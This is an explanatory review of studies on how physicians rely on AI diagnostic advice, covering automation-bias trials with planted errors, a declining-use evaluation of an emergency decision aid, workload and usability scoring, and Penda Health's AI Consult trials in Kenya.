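*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and it is one possible cause of overreliance.

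All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual references. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had put errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the study's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and detectable by a trained doctor.

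Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% when half of them were flawed. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

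These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, a flawed recommendation lowered scores on its own case by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted GPT-4o, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

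The trial had no group without AI, so it is harder to claim that the bad advice caused harm. Part of the gap may come from help that the first group got and the second did not. If these physicians would have scored 73% without AI, then advice with errors in half the cases was no better than no advice. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it shows that a 20-hour course did not make people immune to bad advice, but not whether the course helped.

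### An earlier trial with a baseline

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured how clinicians performed without AI. Their 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states, who took part between April 2022 and January 2023. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, which included a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

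Each clinician first judged two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. The next six cases came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. One biased model treated signs of old age, such as low bone density, as evidence of pneumonia. About half the clinicians also saw an image explaining each prediction by highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind it.

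| AI shown | Change from baseline, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased predictions made clinicians less accurate than they had been alone. An average can conceal this harm. If one patient in ten received a biased prediction and the rest a standard one, the accuracy of clinicians shown predictions without explanations would still rise by about 1.5 points overall. The gain would disappear only when about one prediction in five was biased.

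Regulators had suggested that explanations might help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. The biased model's explanations pointed to irrelevant features, some of them outside the lungs, yet Michigan Engineering reports that some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Explanations reduced the damage by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is not statistically significant but doesn't rule out a useful effect. Perhaps clinicians did not know how to read the images, or had no reason to think that bone density was irrelevant.

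These systems were image classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about the written explanations that language models now produce. Those explanations may be more persuasive, but they do not always mislead experienced doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' accuracy did not drop when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to the bad advice more often.

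### Nudges against automation bias

The next trial from the group at Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a different remedy. The registered plan calls for 50 physicians with at least ten hours of AI training, and recruitment was still under way at the end of March 2026. The physicians diagnose six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, some of them incorrect. One group also gets a nudge, a prompt meant to change behaviour without restricting choices. According to the record listed by Syfrah, the nudge combines an anchor based on the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

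A nudge like this could reduce overreliance by making physicians suspicious of all the AI's advice. In the 100-case example, it might make the trusting group behave like the cautious one, with fewer bad switches, more missed corrections and the same 78% accuracy. The result on cases with flawed advice therefore means little without the result on cases with sound advice.

Researchers who plant the errors can colour the recommendations accurately because they know which ones are wrong. That information isn't available to software in a hospital, and a confident green signal next to a wrong diagnosis could make matters worse. A trial can show that physicians respond to a good warning, but technical evaluation is needed to determine whether a model can produce one.

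### Wrong labels and a treatment that did nothing

Physicians can sometimes discover that software is wrong by watching what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians do this. They recruited physicians through Prolific, a platform for online research participants, and analysed data from 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Participants reported their own profession, but their answers to two further questions had to match the platform's filter. On average they had more than ten years of experience.

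Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless, because both groups had the same chance of recovery. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

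| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The labels changed both what physicians did and what they believed. The gap between the two ratings was 18.5 points in the first experiment (95% interval about 13 to 24) and 20.4 in the second (about 15 to 26), with both intervals derived from the reported test statistics. In the first experiment, the average physician left 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated. About 3 of those 13 would recover without the drug, compared with about 9 with it.

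Following the labels also limited what physicians could learn. In the first experiment, they left only about 3 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. A lack of untreated patients is a weaker explanation for misjudging the drug in the second experiment. The average physician left 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, the same proportion as among the treated, yet still rated the drug at 47.

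The AI does not explain all of this error, because physicians in the second experiment rated the drug far above zero even for patients the AI had labelled as poor candidates. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which is the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported that percentage without comparing it with recovery among untreated patients. The experiments had no arm without labels, so it is hard to say how much the AI added to the overestimate. The effect of the labels may also not be specific to AI, since Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet users in experiments that did not explicitly attribute the classification to an AI.

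Deferring to the labels may have been a sensible response to uncertainty. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and probably assumed that someone had validated the classification. Vinas and colleagues accept that possibility, since doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, but they argue that the recovery rates should at least have changed the physicians' ratings. That seems right for the second experiment. In the first, however, the physicians' rating for "lowly sensitive" patients was almost exactly correct, and their mistake was overrating the drug for the others.

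### How far planted errors resemble real ones

The AI in these trials was wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the average losses do not apply in practice. If a wrong recommendation causes a 28-point loss but only one in 20 is wrong, the average loss is 1.4 points. How physicians respond to a wrong recommendation may carry over better, though it probably depends on how common errors are. A physician who has just caught two mistakes will check the next recommendation more carefully, so in this respect a trial with many errors may underestimate overreliance.

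One way to deal with this is to let participants build trust in the AI first. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy was 82.3% with correct suggestions and 45.5% with wrong ones. Among inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These drops are much larger than any in the kidney trial, where clinicians almost never gave up a right answer. The early run of correct suggestions may be one reason, but the tasks also differed, and the radiologists did not have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion.

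Planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers made faulty explanations by shuffling the factors behind a recommended insulin dose, and experts then removed any that were plausible. Nobody screens a real model's errors this way, so they can include plausible ones, which are the most dangerous.

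Planted errors can also fall on different cases than a real model's errors. A real model tends to fail on difficult cases, where the physician may well be wrong too and has no right answer to abandon. Researchers who plant an error in a case that most doctors would solve create more opportunities for harm. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the previous one, and nobody knows which is larger.

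Participants may also suspect a test. Qazi's physicians had completed a course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), which mentioned that some recommendations would be deliberately flawed, was also public before the trial began. Suspicion would make people more careful, so the true effect could be larger. But suspicion may be less common than expected. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), most physicians who made harmful decisions with a misleading AI reported nothing unusual about it.

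Studies of natural errors avoid these problems. *Black Box Warning* cites one in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. But such records cannot show what the same clinicians would have decided without the computer's reading. Researchers can also look for traces of AI advice in routine work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a statistical classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not. This suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessment. It doesn't show what they would do with a seriously wrong assessment, and such assessments may have been rare in the trial.

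The best reason to plant errors is that real ones can be rare. The 22 physicians who received flawed advice in Lahore assessed 66 cases in which the advice contained an error. If an AI product made a dangerous error once in 200 cases, researchers would need about 13,200 ordinary cases to observe 66 errors, and they would have to recognise each one when it occurred. Even then, they could not compare physicians' responses to right and wrong advice on the same case. A planted-error trial can estimate how often physicians follow bad advice, and a separate study of the product can estimate how often it gives such advice. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of the risk that a physician will follow bad advice in a given case, provided that physicians respond to planted and real errors alike.

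### Deception and debriefing

A planted-error trial usually requires some deception, because a physician who knows which advice is false will not follow it. The researchers in the insulin study did not tell physicians that the explanations were faulty. An ethics board approved the first Lahore trial two months before it began, and another approved the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, whose participants gave informed consent. Researchers can use the consent form to tell participants that some details will be withheld until the end, but warning them about errors in the advice would weaken the test.

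Researchers should debrief participants afterwards, telling them which cases contained false advice, why it was false, and what the correct diagnosis was. Debriefing matters more for physicians than for most experimental subjects, because they might remember a convincing but false claim about a real disease and act on it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes an exercise for second-year medical students, recommends a debriefing led by faculty. In a trial that lasts weeks, a physician who learns about the errors on the first day may tell colleagues who have yet to take part. Researchers can wait until the last session, but participants will be treating patients in the meantime. Using an invented disease such as Lyndsay syndrome largely avoids the problem but makes the task less realistic.

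## Emergency physicians: usability and workload during real shifts

In most vignette trials, physicians work on one case at a time, in an hour set aside for the study. Emergency physicians look after several patients at once and must decide for each one whether a decision aid is worth opening, so even good advice has little effect if few of them look at it.

Low use was a problem for SHAKED, a decision aid built on several large language models at Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, Israel. According to AFORAM's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), an article from a group that supports the hospital, SHAKED reads a patient's history, symptoms and laboratory results, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and updates its analysis as new results arrive. It also warns physicians about patients who may deteriorate. In one case, a young woman appeared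 to be having a stroke. SHAKED flagged a complex dental procedure she had undergone two weeks earlier, and a specialist then diagnosed acute gum inflammation. Such cases show that the tool can help, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Four weeks in two emergency units

A prospective evaluation of SHAKED in *Nature Medicine* (2026) followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had access to SHAKED. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for first clinical tests of AI decision support, covers early-stage studies like this one. The table gives the results as summarised by Yesil (2026) in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*.

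| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampled outputs that expert reviewers rated clinically appropriate | 99 of 100 |
| Adverse events | None |
| Length of stay | 4.9 hours in both units (p = 0.99) |
| Consultation cycle time | 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED (p = 0.077) |
| Use of SHAKED over the study | Fell from 68% to 30% |
| Odds of use for each further hour on shift | 28% lower (95% interval 17% to 38% lower) |

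The advice seems to have been sound. A result of 99 appropriate outputs out of 100 is compatible with a true share between about 95% and almost 100%. But an appropriate suggestion may add nothing if the physician has already thought of it. The absence of adverse events is weaker evidence, because serious harm is rare. If half the patients were in the unit with SHAKED, the true rate of adverse events could still have been as high as 1 in 190.

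SHAKED's developers have claimed much larger time savings than the study found. In July, they said the tool had shortened the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes (Ynetnews, *A New Era of Emergency Medicine*, 2026). The study's p-value implies a 95% interval for the change in consultation waits from about 20 minutes shorter to 1 minute longer, which excludes a 25-minute reduction. The two figures may measure slightly different things, the claim covers six months of use in both the adult and paediatric departments, and the tool may have improved. Still, the study had a comparison group, and other changes in the hospital could have shortened waits over those six months.

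The comparison also has weaknesses. The trial registration that Syfrah lists describes an observational study without random assignment, so one unit may have had sicker patients or more staff. Shahar Shelly, the principal investigator named in the registration, also initiated and developed SHAKED.

Low use makes any benefit harder to detect. Suppose SHAKED shortens a patient's stay by 20 minutes whenever a physician opens it. If physicians open it for half their patients, the average stay falls by only 10 minutes, or about 3% of 4.9 hours. Counting only the patients for whom they opened it would not solve the problem, because physicians decided when to open it and probably did so for the more complicated patients.

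### Turning the odds ratio into probabilities

A 28% fall in the odds is smaller than a fall of 28 percentage points in the probability. Suppose a physician opens SHAKED for 60% of patients at the start of an eight-hour shift. The odds are 60/40, or 1.5. After one hour they are 1.5 × 0.72, or 1.08, which is a probability of 1.08/2.08, or 52%, a drop of 8 percentage points. Each further hour multiplies the odds by 0.72.

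| Hours on shift | Odds of use | Probability of use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 6 | 0.21 | 17% |
| 8 | 0.11 | 10% |

Use falls by 8 percentage points in the first hour and by about 3 in the last. The starting value of 60% is invented, and the calculation assumes that every hour has the same effect. The uncertainty also accumulates, so the two ends of the confidence interval, 0.62 and 0.83, would give a probability of use of 3% or 25% after eight hours.

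### Fatigue, crowding or fading novelty

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which is a plausible reason for the fall within a shift. It is a poor explanation for the fall from 68% to 30% over four weeks, because physicians normally rest between shifts. The odds of use fell from 2.13 to 0.43 over the study, a factor of about five. Each hour on shift multiplied the odds by 0.72, so time on shift could produce that fall only if physicians saw patients, on average, nearly five hours later in their shifts at the end of the study than at the beginning.

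Fading novelty fits the decline over weeks better. Physicians may try a new tool out of curiosity, or because they know researchers are interested, and then return to their habits. They may also learn which patients it is useful for. Yesil reports that the odds of use were about three times as high during radiology consultations, which would raise a 30% chance of use to 56%. If physicians had learned to open SHAKED for the third of patients who needed it most, the decline would not be a concern.

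Crowding could explain the fall within a shift as well as fatigue can. In a department that fills up during the day, a physician is busier and more tired in the seventh hour than in the first. Toward the end of a shift, physicians may also spend more of their time on patients they have already assessed, for whom a list of possible diagnoses comes too late.

Comparing the two units cannot separate these explanations, because physicians in the other unit had no tool to stop using. Usage logs could help if researchers combined them with staff rotas and patient numbers. Where shifts start at different times, two physicians may face the same crowd when one is in the second hour of a shift and the other is in the eighth. If tool use consistently differed within such pairs, crowding would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could measure the decline over weeks separately by comparing the second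 hour of shifts in week one with the second hour in week four. To test for novelty, a hospital could give half its physicians the tool two weeks later than the rest. If novelty matters, the late starters should use it more than their colleagues do in those same weeks.

Use does not always fade. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital built into its patient records. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, and more than half the clinicians used it at least weekly. They mainly asked for summaries, information and draft notes, which replace work they would otherwise do themselves, whereas a list of diagnoses gives a physician more to read. However, each user averaged only about three conversations a month, and a physician who uses a tool once a week may ignore it for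 nearly every patient, so weekly use is hard to compare with use per patient.

### Scoring workload and usability

Researchers usually use a questionnaire to measure how much effort a tool takes to use, because a log can show that a physician stopped opening the tool but not how hard it was to use. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s (*Synthetic TLX*, 2026). People rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100, and the average is the raw score. In the original version, they also compare the aspects in 15 pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each aspect's weight is the number of times they choose it.

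An emergency physician might give these answers after a busy hour:

| Aspect | Rating | Times chosen | Rating × times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Total | 360 | 15 | 1,140 |

The raw score is 360/6, or 60, and the weighted score is 1,140/15, or 76, so raw scores from one study can't be compared directly with weighted scores from another. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviews 21 studies and reports further variations, including short forms with three or four questions.

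People fill in the NASA-TLX after the task, so one score covers the whole period and depends on memory. It may not reflect five minutes that a physician spent struggling with the software in a quiet hour. The results also depend on who answers. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* describes two surveys in a network of emergency departments that introduced software to draft notes from conversations. The average workload score fell from 72.1 to 31.9, but only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the first survey and 15 the second. All 15 were active users of the software, so the second average excluded anyone who had tried it and given up.

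The System Usability Scale (SUS) measures how easy a system is to use. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable. The researcher subtracts 1 from each answer to a favourable statement, subtracts each answer to an unfavourable one from 5, and multiplies the sum of the results by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100.

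Suppose a physician answers 4, 4, 4, 5 and 4 to the favourable statements. These become 3, 3, 3, 4 and 3, a total of 16. Answers of 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3 to the unfavourable statements become 3, 2, 3, 3 and 2, a total of 13. The two totals add up to 29, and multiplying by 2.5 gives a score of 72.5. The score is not a percentage, and it doesn't show what needs fixing or how good the advice is.

### Timing and watching people at work

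Task time doesn't depend on physicians' opinions, but it is ambiguous because a physician who finishes sooner may have worked more efficiently or checked less. Task time and perceived workload also don't always change together. In a study of prostate scans that Gong and colleagues include, radiologists' reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes after AI was introduced, but their NASA-TLX workload scores did not change significantly.

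Usage logs record what people opened and clicked at any hour, with no need to ask them anything. But the logs don't show whether anyone read an open window, and they don't record when a physician hears SHAKED's suggestion from a colleague.

To count interruptions, an observer follows a physician and notes each time an alert, a call or a colleague interrupts a task, how long the interruption lasts and whether the physician returns to the task. A simple count does not distinguish pointless alerts from timely warnings. The observer's presence may also change how people behave.

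Observation can reveal how clinicians respond to prompts, which a log of displayed prompts would miss. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* (Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) tested TraumaFlow, tablet software that prompts trauma teams to follow treatment guidelines. When possible, the first author went to the trauma room and noted what happened to the prompts. Of 74 prompts that called for something the team had not yet done or conflicted with its plans, the team acted on 37% and neither followed nor discussed 47%. The other 16% were unsuitable, such as a suggestion to give a tetanus booster to a patient without an open wound.

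Eye tracking records where people look, how long they look there, and the width of their pupils, which changes with mental effort. In *Radiology AI Lab*, four participants read 32 chest CT scans with and without AI annotations. They took about 4 minutes per scan either way, but their eye movements and pupils changed in directions that earlier research associates with lower mental effort. Eye tracking may detect differences that don't show up in reading time. But pupils also respond to light, and annotations change what is on the screen, so these changes may not reflect effort alone. Someone can also look straight at a warning without understanding it, and the equipment is hard to use with a physician who walks between patients.

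Thinking aloud shows researchers most directly what users misunderstand. As users work through a case, they say what they are looking at and why. A physician might say, "It says 30%, so it thinks she's fine," when 30% is a dangerously high risk for that condition. The method works with a handful of people and can expose a confusing screen before a trial begins. But talking slows people down and may make them reason more carefully than usual. Experts also often leave out steps that have become automatic. Physicians can't comment freely on a diagnosis in front of the patient, so thinking aloud belongs in a simulation.

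### Lower workload in a quiet office

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* combined several of these measures in its crossover study. The tool, AICare, charts how a patient's risk has changed from visit to visit, lists the factors behind it and adds a short recommendation from a language model. The study's 16 participants were mostly physicians, with two nurses, two medical students and an intern. They estimated either the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year or the risk that a pregnant woman would give birth early. Each worked in a quiet office after a ten-minute tutorial.

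Participants reported significantly lower workload on the NASA-TLX with AICare (p = 0.023) and were more confident (p = 0.018). They were no faster, taking 118 seconds per case with the tool and 113 without it. The eight participants in the accuracy analysis gave 29 correct answers out of 40 with AICare (72.5%) and 25 out of 40 without it (62.5%), which was not a significant difference. The average System Usability Scale score was 63.9, which the researchers call marginally acceptable. Several participants found the risk chart messy or overwhelming when it showed many measurements at once.

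Less experienced participants reported the clearest reduction in workload. But the three included in the accuracy analysis got 9 of 15 cases right with AICare and 11 of 15 without it. A difference of two answers is far too small to show harm, but it illustrates the risk that work feels easier because people check less. Screen recordings showed that senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk chart more often than juniors did. The researchers interpret this as a deliberate effort to test the AI's reasoning, which is plausible, but only three juniors had usable recordings.

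The design also does not separate the effect of the AI from that of the interactive charts. Without AICare, participants saw the same records in a static summary with no interactive charts, so good charts without any AI might have reduced their workload just as much.

Evidence from emergency care is less encouraging. Physicians treating trauma patients rated their workload at an average of 35.0 on the raw NASA-TLX in 30 cases with TraumaFlow and 34.7 in 10 cases without it. With so few cases, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 11 points in either direction. Bruckelt and colleagues also had the physicians complete the usual paper form after using TraumaFlow, so the study did not test whether the software could save them that work.

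Gong and colleagues found three studies of decision support, with conflicting results. In simulations, one tool roughly halved physicians' ratings of mental demand, and another, for decisions about massive blood transfusions, lowered the average workload score from 64.5 to 57.1. But after a working paediatric emergency department introduced a tool that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the average workload score rose from 43 to 57. How a tool delivers its alerts probably matters here, as it did in Kenyan clinics.

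This pattern suggests that simulations may make tools look less demanding than they are on a shift, where clinicians must handle each prompt while caring for other patients. But the tools and the settings both differed, and Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. Decision support can also reduce workload outside simulations. In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, clinicians rated their workload at 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6 for assessments with an AI report and 3.9 for those with ordinary referral information, a small but statistically clear difference.

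### An accurate model in Thai eye clinics

Questionnaires about software can also miss problems in the rooms where people use it. An early and influential example comes from Thailand. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so nurses there photograph patients' eyes to find those who need treatment. The country had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists, and Google developed an image classifier to assess the photographs.

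The classifier had done well in a technical evaluation. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess, so the test could not show what would happen when a nurse took a photograph that was too dark or blurred.

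Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics. They found a conflict between the image quality the system required and the quality that clinics with limited resources could provide. A strict threshold helps prevent wrong results from poor images, but it also means that a nurse with a queue of patients has to retake the photograph or send the patient to a specialist without a result.

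Internet connections also caused trouble. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, lists slow internet access among the obstacles to large-scale screening of this kind, along with problems with cameras and their operators. If software has to send each photograph elsewhere for analysis, a slow connection keeps the patient waiting however fast the model is.

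The model remained accurate in working clinics. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of 7,651 patients in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020, the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Specialists also checked every image as a precaution. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, some of them because their photographs were ungradable. The model's accuracy made no difference for patients with ungradable photographs, and some of them may have travelled to a specialist only to learn that their eyes were healthy.

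## Clinicians in Kenya: better records, no proven gain for patients

Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, also found that clinicians often left its decision aid unopened, so it rebuilt the software. The tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during the visit. Penda and several research groups evaluated it repeatedly, starting with an internal audit of 100 cases and ending with a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes.

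Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a team that may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask. Penda had earlier tried software with fixed decision trees. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year after Penda introduced the software, though other work to improve quality also helped. But the decision trees covered only some common conditions, whereas a language model can comment on any case.

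### A button that clinicians could skip

To use the first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, a clinician clicked a button in the patient's record, chose a type of feedback and received comments from an OpenAI model. Penda's quality team scored 100 randomly chosen outputs from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 outputs a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not score one because the patient's record contained too little information. Yet clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often did not act on correct advice.

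It took time to reach even 60%. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found in the system's logs that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over the first eight months. In interviews, some clinicians said they used the tool only for complex or unclear cases. They also complained of slow connections and of advice that didn't fit Kenya, such as drugs they could not get. The model once misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. A more basic weakness of a button is that clinicians must suspect a mistake before they ask for help, so those who are confidently wrong have no reason to click it.

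A larger review was less favourable than Penda's audit. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 uses of the button from mid-2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), 37 of which raised major concerns. Penda's team had found none. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, the chance of seeing none in 99 random cases would be below 1 in 1,000, so the two groups must have applied different standards or looked at different kinds of output. For major concerns alone, the chance of seeing none would be about 8%.

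In 62% of the visits, the clinician changed nothing in response to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues report that 58% of the harmful recommendations appeared at least partly in the final notes, while helpful advice reduced the risk in only 22% of the cases where the original notes were unsafe. Comparing these two figures probably exaggerates how much clinicians followed wrong advice and ignored right advice. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. If the clinician then left the notes alone, the mistake would appear in the final version even though the clinician hadn't followed any new advice.

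### Deciding when to interrupt

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then leave the plan unchanged.

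The check was difficult to time. Penda first ran it when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Penda solved this by running the check each time the clinician left a field. But closing a red window also counted as leaving a field, so it triggered another check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another red window. Engineers had to stop window closings from triggering the check.

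The threshold for each colour came mainly from written instructions and examples in the prompt. Penda made missing vital signs a red alert, because a clinician can't safely choose tests or a diagnosis without them. Gaps in the patient's history also set off red alerts at first. Asking for the missing details was reasonable, but filling every gap would have changed the clinicians' routine too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. If alerts are too frequent, people start dismissing them unread, which researchers call alert fatigue.

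Some problems appeared only when clinicians used the system. Without a green tick, they waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and saw that many simultaneous requests had made the system too slow to be useful. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower models that reason for longer, because late advice is easy to ignore.

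Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the record was still red. It also ran the software invisibly for clinicians without access, to see which alerts they would have received. At first, the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so even the faster, better-timed alerts were changing little. Penda then appointed clinicians at each clinic to coach their colleagues, and it showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others.

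The colours were related to the quality of care. Independent physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%, so green was a poor guarantee. For the choice of tests, quality did not differ significantly by colour.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda tested the new version by giving access to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, although the two groups they compare add up to 39,579. The main analysis starts with visits in March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about AI Consult, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

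Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) in relative terms. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevents one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits and one treatment error in every 13.9. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 34.5% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 56.6% to 49.4%.

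An error rate above 50% is surprisingly high. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that high starting error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the reported gains. Physicians rating the same visit also often disagreed on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). This disagreement doesn't favour either group, but it makes the absolute numbers hard to trust, and Penda's estimate that the tool would prevent 29,000 treatment errors a year depends on them.

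A more important limitation is that the physicians rating the care saw only what the clinician had written. AI Consult prompts clinicians to add missing details, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Suppose two clinicians give the same advice about when to bring a child back, but only the one using AI Consult writes it down. A rater would judge that clinician's care to be better. Fuller notes don't as easily explain why raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate a similar tool at two Nigerian clinics, so researchers can compare the health worker's own account with other evidence.

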